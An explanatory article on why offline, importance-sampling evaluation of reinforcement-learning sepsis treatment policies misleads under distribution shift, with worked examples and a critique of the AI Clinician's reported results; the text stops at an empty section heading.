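# Distribution shift in clinical reinforcement learning: why offline evaluation of treatment policies misleads

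## Learning and testing treatment policies from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the circumstances of the next. A program normally learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many medical problems also involve sequences of decisions, such as dosing drugs over several days in intensive care. Because a program can't be allowed to experiment freely on patients, most clinical reinforcement learning is done offline. Researchers use existing hospital records to compute a rule for treating patients that they hope will produce better outcomes than the recorded care.

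Researchers then have to test the rule, again without trying it on patients. They do this with off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one way of treating patients to estimate how well another would work. The main obstacle is distribution shift, meaning that the new rule would lead to treatments and patient conditions that differ from those in the records. The evidence weakens as this difference grows.

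### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is the field's recurring test case. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) attributes this to sequential treatment, serious outcomes and large collections of records. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the most severe form, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

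Clinicians have two main ways of raising blood pressure. Intravenous fluids fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid collects in the tissues and can damage the organs, so the balance between the two matters. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. The target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg. For patients whose circulation is still poor after that first volume, the panel suggests either liberal or restrictive use of fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Similar patients therefore receive different doses. Learning from records depends on this variation, because without it there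 would be no treatments to compare.

### The decision problem

Most of this research draws on MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, which now covers 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database in ordinary language. Much of the sepsis work uses the previous version, MIMIC-III, from which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) drew 19,275 patients with sepsis for *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. All of these patients were treated at one hospital, so the "clinicians" in such a study are that hospital's staff and reflect its habits.

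Researchers turn a hospital stay into a sequence of decisions by dividing it into steps, usually of four hours. Ten of the thirteen sepsis studies that Sun and Tang (2025) list in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* used only four-hour steps. The convention spread from the AI Clinician, the system presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It is a compromise, since a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, and a single summary of the period hides this.

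At each step the patient has a *state*, a summary of what the records show so far, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. Gottesman and colleagues used 47 such features. The way these features are compressed can change the learned policy considerably. In one experiment they sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states, and learned a policy. They then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original in only 26% of cases.

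The *action* is the total volume of fluid and the highest rate of vasopressor given during the step. Each dose has five levels, which makes 25 possible actions. Studies set the boundaries between levels differently, some by quartiles of what clinicians prescribed. Sun and Tang used fixed clinical thresholds, which for a four-hour step are as follows.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor rate (µg per kg per minute) |
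|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The *reward* usually comes once, at the end, and depends on survival. Sun and Tang give 100 points if the patient lives and 0 otherwise; Gottesman and colleagues give 100 for survival and subtract 100 for death. Some studies also discount the reward, multiplying it by a factor slightly below one for each step before it arrives. These conventions change the scores a good deal, even for the same patients and the same deaths. In the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, 21% of patients died. Without discounting, their clinicians score 79 on a scale of 100 and 0, and 58 on a scale of plus and minus 100. With their discount of 0.95 per step, over an average of 13 steps, the 58 falls to about 30.

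Some notation makes the rest precise. Write $s_t$ for the patient's state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ for a patient in state $s$. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0,\; s_1, a_1, r_1,\; \dots,\; s_T),$$

and its *return* is the total reward, $G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (with $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting). The *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' own pattern of decisions, which produced the records. The *evaluation policy* $\pi_e$ is the new one whose results researchers want to know.

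### The evaluation question

The value of the new policy is its average return over the patients it would treat. Off-policy evaluation asks for that average when somebody else treated all the patients:

$$\text{estimate } V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_e}\left[G(\tau)\right] \quad \text{from} \quad \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n \sim \pi_b .$$

The most direct way to evaluate $\pi_e$ would be to use it on many patients and average the outcomes. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, call that infeasible or even unethical. Besides the general rule against experimenting without evidence, a further reason for caution is that learned policies sometimes give dangerous advice. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis patients, the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest, those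 with high organ-failure scores, which no intensive-care doctor would accept.

A randomized trial can still come later, once there is some reason to expect benefit. Zhao arranges the evidence for such systems in six ascending levels, with estimation from records at the third and prospective study at the fifth. Offline evaluation therefore comes before a policy is tried on patients, and an error in it can let a harmful policy reach them or stop a useful one.

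### Action shift and state shift

The advice to leave the sickest patients almost untreated came from a gap in the records. Patients with severe organ failure mostly receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment has a low estimated return. Hardly any of them went untreated, so the estimate for minimal treatment is an extrapolation. The algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, and an estimate unsupported by data can easily be too high. Riachi and colleagues note more generally that learning from a fixed set of records tends to overestimate the return of combinations of state and action that the records lack. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) still describes value maximisation as drifting toward treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

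This is *action shift*: the policy picks treatments that clinicians rarely gave to such patients. *State shift* comes about more slowly. A policy's earlier choices change the patient, and they may bring the patient into conditions that the records hardly contain. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, point out that in such regions the effect of any action is counterfactual, even of a perfectly ordinary one. The probability of a trajectory shows where each shift enters:

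$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $p(s_0)$ describes patients' condition on arrival, and $P$ describes how their bodies respond to treatment. Neither depends on who chooses the doses. Replacing $\pi_b$ with $\pi_e$ changes only the factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, a change called action shift, but each changed action affects all later states through $P$.

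For example, a hypothetical 70 kg woman with pneumonia has received the first 2.1 litres of fluid, and her mean arterial pressure is still only 58 mm Hg.

*Hours 0 to 4.* Clinicians usually give patients like her another 500 to 1,000 mL of fluid and a low dose of vasopressor. The evaluation policy gives no fluid and a level 3 dose of vasopressor. Suppose clinicians chose this treatment for 2 in every 100 such patients, so that $\pi_b(a_0 \mid s_0) = 0.02$. There is only action shift so far, because her condition is common in the records but the policy's treatment for it is rare.

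*Hours 4 to 8.* Her blood pressure has risen to 70, but she is on a high dose of vasopressor and has received little fluid. Recorded patients on that dose had nearly always received several litres more, and reached it because fluid had failed. The policy now holds the vasopressor steady and adds 500 mL of fluid, as many clinicians would for someone on such a dose. But the policy's first choice has caused state shift by putting her in a condition that few recorded patients were ever in, so the records contain little evidence of what this action does for a patient like her.

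Between hours 8 and 12, her urine output falls and her blood pressure starts to fall too. The policy raises the vasopressor to the highest level and gives no more fluid. Clinicians seldom saw this condition and seldom chose this treatment. Of 1,000 patients who began as she did, 20 match the policy after four hours. If half of those also received the policy's second treatment, 10 match after eight hours, and if a fifth of those 10 received its third, 2 match after twelve.

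The policy may still be right. Restricting fluid is a respectable strategy, and she might do well on it. But the records contain almost no evidence for judging it, and less at each step. Zhao therefore treats the distance between a new policy and historical practice as a measure of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested.

### When the records can answer

Statisticians studied this problem, under the name of dynamic treatment regimes, long before it reached machine learning. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules, one for each decision point, that fit treatment to a patient's changing condition. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) traces the standard methods to work by James Robins in 1986 and Susan Murphy in 2003.

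That tradition provides the conditions under which records of ordinary care can be used to learn what a different policy would have achieved. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) states three that matter here, along with the assumption that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

Consistency requires that outcomes correspond to the treatments recorded. Zhao notes that a recorded action may be the dose ordered, not the dose a nurse delivered. The dose grid also groups different doses together. A patient who received 1,000 mL in four hours and one who received 1,900 mL both count as level 3, so the recorded outcomes for level 3 come from a mixture of doses. A policy that always delivers level 3 as 1,500 mL is a slightly different treatment from the one in the records.

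The records must also contain every reason for treatment that bears on the outcome, so that, given the recorded history, the clinician's choice carries no further information about how the patient would have fared under each option. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test on the records can confirm this. Researchers have to argue for it from clinical knowledge. When the condition fails, the problem is called unmeasured confounding.

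Finally there must be overlap, also called positivity. For evaluating a single policy it requires that

$$\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$$

in every state $s$ that patients could reach under $\pi_e$. Wang and Tom ask for more, a positive probability of every admissible treatment, because they search for the best regime among all of them. The words "could reach under $\pi_e$" bring state shift into the condition: it is not enough for clinicians to have given the policy's treatments to the patients they happened to see.

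Researchers can partly check overlap against the data. According to *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025), failures appear as treatment rules that clinicians follow almost without exception, or as extremely rare treatment sequences. If every patient whose pressure falls below some threshold receives a vasopressor, researchers cannot learn from the records what happens to such patients without one. Even when a policy satisfies overlap, it can be nearly impossible to evaluate. Overlap holds at the first step for the woman with pneumonia, since a chance of 2 in 100 is greater than zero. With unlimited records that would be enough, but a database of some 19,000 sepsis patients, only a fraction of whom resemble her, may leave only a handful of people to learn from.

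## Importance sampling: reweighting recorded patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to the few patients whose recorded treatment matches what the new policy would choose. Suppose clinicians chose a treatment for 2 in every 100 similar patients, and the new policy would choose it for all 100. Each of those 2 patients gets a weight of 50, and the other 98 get a weight of zero. Statisticians had long used this kind of reweighting to learn about one distribution from samples of another. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied it to sequences of decisions.

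### Why the patients' physiology cancels

The value of the new policy is a sum over every possible trajectory, with each return multiplied by the probability of that trajectory under $\pi_e$. Multiplying and dividing by the trajectory's probability under the clinicians' policy changes nothing:

$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\, \frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\, G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_b}\left[w(\tau)\, G(\tau)\right].$$

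The last expression is an average over trajectories that clinicians produce, which are the ones in the records. The division is valid only where $p_{\pi_b}(\tau) > 0$, so the identity requires overlap. Without overlap, the trajectories that clinicians never produce drop out of the sum, and if returns run from 0 to 100, the average is too low.

The importance weight $w(\tau)$ looks hard to compute, because both of its probabilities contain the unknown terms for patients' arrival, $p(s_0)$, and response to treatment, $P$. But these terms do not depend on the policy, so they cancel:

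$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weights depend only on ratios of action probabilities, so researchers need no model of sepsis. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, note that the method also does not assume the Markov property, under which the current state alone determines what is likely to happen next. Researchers know $\pi_e$ because they wrote it, but they have to estimate $\pi_b$ from the same records, and errors in that estimate multiply from step to step.

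Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio at step $t$. In any state, its average over the clinicians' choices is

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s) = 1,$$

so the weights also average one over a large enough database.

### Four ways of averaging

Let $w_t = \rho_0 \rho_1 \cdots \rho_t$ be a patient's weight up to step $t$, and let $i$ number the $n$ patients. *Ordinary importance sampling* (IS) applies the identity directly:

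$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^{(i)} G^{(i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that if researchers repeated the study on many databases of the same size, their estimates would average out to the true value. Any single estimate may still be far off, and the variance measures how widely the estimates scatter. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so accepting a little bias can lower the error if it greatly reduces the variance.

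Ordinary IS multiplies the whole return by every ratio in the stay, although a reward in hour 4 cannot depend on a dose in hour 40. *Per-decision importance sampling* (PDIS) weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w_t^{(i)} r_t^{(i)}.$$

The later ratios average one, so leaving them out introduces no bias. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proves that each term of this sum has no more variance than the matching term in ordinary IS. The total can still have more variance because the terms are correlated. Liu and colleagues constructed small two-step problems to show this. In one, the variance was 0.24 for PDIS and 0.12 for ordinary IS, while in another it was 0.45 for PDIS and 0.54 for ordinary IS. In most sepsis studies, the only reward comes at the end, so there are no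 later ratios to drop and the two estimates are identical.

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w^{(i)} G^{(i)}}{\sum_i w^{(i)}}.$$

A patient with a very large weight now increases the denominator as well as the numerator, which keeps the estimate from jumping. This introduces bias in small samples, but the estimator is still consistent. It converges on the true value as the number of records grows, because the ratio of the sum of the weights to $n$ approaches 1. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked lists, where positions in the list correspond to time steps. On lists of 14 items, normalising the weights cut the variance of one estimator from 313.7 to 6.5 and raised its squared bias from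 1.0 to 4.0.

The two ideas combine in *consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling* (CWPDIS), which normalises separately at each step:

$$\hat V_{\text{CWPDIS}} = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\sum_i w_t^{(i)} r_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_t^{(i)}}.$$

According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), researchers regard this as the most practical point estimator of the family. The word "consistent" distinguishes it from an earlier version by Precup and colleagues, who divided the whole expression by a single sum of weights over all patients and steps. That version is not consistent, although they stated that it was. If the two policies are identical, every weight is one, so for ten-step stays with an average return of 80 and no discounting, the formula gives 8 instead of 80, however many patients there are. This probably helps to explain a result that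 surprised them. On 100 randomly generated decision problems, WIS did much better than ordinary IS, but their weighted per-decision estimator did fairly poorly.

Hospital stays also differ in length, and a long stay usually ends with a smaller weight than a short one because it multiplies more ratios. Normalising all patients' weights by a single denominator therefore favours short stays. Sun and Tang handle this by normalising at each step over only the patients whose stay lasted that long. Weighted estimates of this kind are still standard. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a study of intensive-care treatment policies, reports WIS, a weighted per-decision estimate and a doubly robust estimate, which adds a fitted model of outcomes.

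### Five patients by hand

In a simple example, a patient's stay has two steps, and at each step the patient receives either a vasopressor (V) or fluid (F). Clinicians choose V with probability 0.25, and the evaluation policy chooses it with probability 0.75. Each V in a patient's record contributes a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each F contributes a ratio of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The return is 100 for patients who live and 0 for those who die.

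| Patient | Treatments | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | V, V | 3 × 3 = 9 | 100 | 900 |
| B | V, F | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | F, V | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 100 | 100 |
| D | F, F | 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 | 100 | 11 |
| E | F, F | 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11.22 | | 1,011 |

Three of the five patients survived, so the clinicians score 60. For the new policy, ordinary IS gives 1,011/5 = 202, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. WIS gives 1,011/11.22 = 90, which is plausible but depends almost entirely on patient A. If A had died, ordinary IS would have given 22 and WIS 10.

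Only 1 patient in 16 receives V twice under the clinicians' policy, so many samples of five would contain nobody like A. Ordinary IS usually gives too low an estimate in those samples and estimates like 202 in the others. These errors average out over many samples, so the estimator can be unbiased and still be of little use on any one set of records.

### How length defeats the method

Many learned policies are deterministic, recommending one dose for each state. A recorded patient then has a weight above zero only if clinicians gave the recommended dose at every step. If they do so with probability $p$ at each step, a full match over $T$ steps has probability $p^T$. Over three days of four-hour steps ($T = 18$), with $p = 0.3$, this is about 4 in 10 billion. Finding one such patient would take about 2.6 billion records on average, more than fifty years of the world's sepsis cases. With $p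 = 0.9$, the probability is about 15%.

The variance follows from the same numbers. The weight equals $p^{-T}$ with probability $p^T$ and is zero otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = p^T \cdot p^{-T} = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = p^T \cdot p^{-2T} = p^{-T}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(w) = p^{-T} - 1.$$

Each further step multiplies the mean square of the weight by $1/p$. If a fraction $v$ of patients would survive under the new policy, the ordinary estimate on the scale of 0 to 100 has variance

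$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IS}}) = \frac{100^2}{n}\left(v\,p^{-T} - v^2\right).$$

The table applies this with $v = 0.8$ to 19,275 patients, the size of Gottesman and colleagues' cohort. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Chance of agreement at each step | Expected matches after one day (6 steps) | Expected matches after three days (18 steps) | Standard error after three days, in points |
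|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,244 | 2,893 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 2,268 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.07 | 330 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.000007 | 32,700 |

The event in the last row is so rare that a researcher with those records would almost certainly find no match, and ordinary IS would give exactly zero. The expected number of matches is a good guide to how much a researcher can learn from the records. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) plotted error against that number, and the curves for different settings nearly overlapped.

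Policies that spread their choices over several doses have the same problem, though in a milder form. Let $M$ be the average of $\rho_t^2$ over the clinicians' choices, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same in every state. Given everything up to step $t-1$, the expected value of $w_t^2$ is $w_{t-1}^2 M$. Applying this once per step gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = M^T, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(w) = M^T - 1.$$

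$M$ is one when the policies are identical and above one otherwise. In the five-patient example, $M = 0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 7/3$. Over 18 steps, $M^T$ is about 4.2 million. Liu and colleagues proved more generally, without assuming a constant $M$, that under mild conditions the variance of ordinary IS grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on the distance between the two policies.

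They also proved that, as a stay lengthens, the weight of a typical trajectory approaches zero even though the average weight remains one. With the probabilities of the example, a typical patient with an 18-step stay receives V four or five times and F the rest, for a weight of about $3^{-9}$, or 1 in 20,000. The highest possible weight is $3^{18}$, about 390 million. The average stays at one because of a few patients with very large weights, whom the researchers will probably never see.

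Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of records needed is roughly $e^D$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over trajectories that the *new* policy would produce. For a deterministic policy this is $p^{-T}$ again. In the example, $D$ is $0.5 \ln 3$ per step, so 18 steps need about $3^9$, or 19,683 patients, which is almost the size of the whole MIMIC-III sepsis cohort. This number is only a threshold, and comfortable accuracy would take many times more patients. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the exact bounds, which include a term for how much the logarithm of the weight varies between trajectories. The standard deviation of that logarithm is about 4 here, which is a factor of more than fifty in the weight itself. With far fewer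 patients than the threshold, the ordinary estimate will probably fall well short of the truth.

Researchers often soften a deterministic policy before evaluating it, so that no patient's weight is exactly zero. Sun and Tang's softened policy follows the original recommendation with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise imitates the clinicians. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and clinicians choose the recommended dose 30% of the time, the ratio is 3.1 for that dose and 0.1 for any other. Softening then reduces $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ over 18 steps only from 2.6 billion to about 200 million.

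Per-decision weighting does not remove the exponential growth either, unless rewards or the discount factor shrink quickly enough over time. Liu and colleagues' *stationary importance sampling* can remove it by replacing the product of ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies bring patients to a given state and action. Its variance can grow as slowly as the square of the number of steps, provided that the state ratios stay within a limit and that researchers know them or can estimate them well. Those ratios are very hard to estimate when a new policy takes patients into conditions that the records hardly contain.

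### Why the weighted estimate looks stable

The ordinary estimator's failures are at least easy to see. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated learned sepsis policies on a scale from −100 to 100, the ordinary estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range, while the weighted estimates looked realistic. The researchers warned that the implausible ordinary estimates should also lower confidence in the weighted ones, because both use the same importance weights.

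The WIS estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns because it is a weighted average of them. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return, so on average it equals the value of the clinicians' policy, whatever policy the researchers meant to evaluate. With more patients, the estimate moves toward the returns of those with the largest weights. For a deterministic policy, it averages the returns of only those patients whose recorded treatments all match the policy, and if there are none, it is undefined (zero divided by zero).

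Patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy can differ from the rest. Suppose a database has 1,000 patients, half with mild sepsis and half with severe sepsis, and the policy never gives fluid or vasopressors. Without treatment, 95% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe patients would live, so the policy's true value is 67.5. Under the clinicians' care, 97% of the mild patients and 65% of the severe patients live, for a value of 81. Clinicians leave a mild patient untreated throughout with probability 1 in 5 and a severe patient with probability 1 in 2,000, so overlap holds. An untreated mild patient therefore has a weight of 5, and an untreated severe patient has a weight of 2,000.

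About 100 mild patients match the policy. The expected number of severe matches is only 0.25, and 78% of such databases have none. In those databases, WIS gives about 95, the survival rate of the mild patients, so never treating anyone appears to save 14 more lives per 100 patients than the clinicians did. If one severe patient does match, the estimate is 99 if that patient lived and 19 if not. The average estimate over all databases of this size is about 85, well above the true 67.5. The bias disappears only when the database is large enough to contain many untreated severe patients.

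Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted per-decision estimator on real patient records to compare a learned policy, the physicians' own policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. The no-treatment policy seemed to outperform the others because the patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors were at lower risk.

A second weighted estimator, CWPDIS, would not have exposed the error in the hypothetical database, because it gives the same 95 as WIS when stays are of equal length and have one reward at the end. Zhao treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, which does not replace examining the assumptions the estimators share. If the weights are right, reweighted groups of patients who received different treatments should resemble each other in age, blood pressure and other recorded features, a property called covariate balance. Researchers commonly check for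 this, but *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) found that the check fails with normalised or clipped weights, which predictably make the groups look balanced as the raw weights become more erratic. In the sepsis data, balance was achievable for only about the first two time steps.

### Why bootstrap intervals can be too narrow

Researchers often report uncertainty with the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new set of $n$ patients from the records, allowing repeats, and recompute the estimate. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The procedure treats the recorded patients as representative of the whole population and uses the variation between redrawn sets to approximate the variation between new groups of patients.

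In the hypothetical database, most sets of records contain no untreated severe patient, so redrawing from them can never produce one. Every recomputed estimate is then a survival rate among roughly 100 untreated mild patients, and the interval runs from about 90 to 99, far above the true value of 67.5. An interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time misses it in at least 78% of databases. The problem is worst when the missing patients are rare and have very large weights, because the remaining weights then look similar and the interval is narrow.

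*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for estimates from a fitted model. The standard bootstrap is valid for these estimates if the data are plentiful and cover the policy well, but these conditions often fail in practice. More refined bootstraps correct for skewed estimates, but they measure the skew in the same records. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) warns that intervals based on the normal distribution may also be unjustified when weights are occasionally very large, because the average may approach a normal distribution too slowly. It recommends clipping, which removes the few samples with extreme weights and gives better intervals but adds some bias. In the sepsis example, on the rare occasions when the records contained untreated severe patients, clipping would discard them and the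 estimate would return to 95.

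## Too few patients treated as the policy recommends

Overlap is a yes-or-no condition, so a treatment that clinicians gave to 1 in 2,000 similar patients meets it, just as one they gave to half does. With a real database, researchers also need to know how many patients received the recommended treatments and how evenly the importance weights are distributed among them.

### Effective sample size

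Researchers summarise this with the *effective sample size* (ESS), roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(w^{(1)} + w^{(2)} + \dots + w^{(n)}\right)^2}{\left(w^{(1)}\right)^2 + \left(w^{(2)}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(w^{(n)}\right)^2}.$$

The ESS equals $n$ when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single patient has all the weight. In the earlier five-patient example, it is 1.5.

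The formula comes from a short variance calculation. Suppose that the patients' returns are independent and share the same variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the weights as fixed numbers. The weighted average then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{WIS}}) = \frac{\sigma^2 \sum_i \left(w^{(i)}\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i w^{(i)}\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{ESS}},$$

which is the variance of a plain average over ESS patients. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, note that the formula is an approximation and needs several assumptions. The calculation above assumes, for instance, that a patient's weight has nothing to do with how the patient fares. In sepsis the two are closely related.

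If 990 of 1,000 patients have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 100, the weights sum to 1,099 and their squares sum to 100,009.9, so the ESS is 1,099² / 100,009.9, or about 12. The ten heavy patients hold 91% of the weight. If one of them had died instead of living, the WIS estimate would fall by 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, about as much as if all 990 of the others had died instead of living. With a survival rate of 80%, $\sigma$ is 40 points, so the standard error is about 11.5 points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 equally weighted patients.

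The average weight over a large database is one, so the ESS is roughly $n / \mathbb{E}[w^2]$. For a deterministic policy that clinicians match with probability $p$ at each step, this is the expected number of complete matches, $n\,p^T$, which shrinks exponentially with the length of the stay, $T$. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) add in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the patients who remain differ from the original group, because each decision removes some kinds of patients more than others.

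In an earlier experiment, Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from 80% of their MIMIC-III cohort and tested it on the other 20%, or 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the average patient. The researchers then tried the deterministic policy closest to ordinary practice, which always gives the dose clinicians most often chose for patients in the same state. Even this policy matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 steps.

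Gottesman and colleagues called these counts effective sample sizes, but the number of non-zero weights is only an upper limit on the formula's result, which is lower whenever those weights are unequal. The learned policy's score therefore rests on the equivalent of at most 25 patients. If 80% of patients survive, the standard error for 25 patients is 8 percentage points, far too large to detect a two- or three-point improvement in mortality.

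### The AI Clinician

Researchers have argued over this problem most directly with the AI Clinician, a system whose four-hour steps later sepsis studies copied. Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units in Philips's eRI database. Each record has 48 variables and covers up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, or 18 steps. The developers left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival.

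The developers used 750 clusters of patients' measurements as states and the usual 25 dose combinations as actions. The reward was 100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after admission and −100 for one who was not, with a discount of 0.99 per step. The eRI data do not include survival at 90 days, so for those data they used death in hospital instead.

The developers first counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. They dropped any transition seen fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that clinicians had given reasonably often. They used the counts to simulate a patient population, and then learned a policy by policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates the value of each treatment in each state, switches every state to its best treatment, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

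The resulting policy was deterministic, so the developers changed it to choose its recommended dose 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other doses.

They repeated the procedure 500 times, with different random selections of the data and different clusterings. Each time, they learned a policy from 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions and scored it on the other 20% (3,417 admissions) with WIS and the bootstrap. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound and tested it on eRI.

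In eRI, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations, and that it rose as the gap widened in either direction.

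The main text gives no effective sample size, but the scores give some indication of it. A survivor whose record fills all 18 steps scores $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, or 84.3, and survivors with shorter records score slightly more. A median of 84.5 therefore implies almost no deaths. If records average about 14 steps, as they do in the MIMIC-III data, it corresponds to a mortality below 2%. In the eRI cohort, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. Different doses of two familiar drugs are very unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten of those deaths.

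The spread of the bootstrap estimates also suggests that they depended on very few patients. In one check, the developers delayed the slower laboratory results by four hours, because clinicians would not have seen them at once. The median and lower quartile of the estimates were then both 85.1, and the upper quartile was 86.0. A single survivor has a return of 85.1 if the record lasts 17 steps and 86.0 if it lasts 16. The match could be a coincidence, but the bootstrap would also produce it if one or two surviving patients carried nearly all the weight.

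### The critics and the reply

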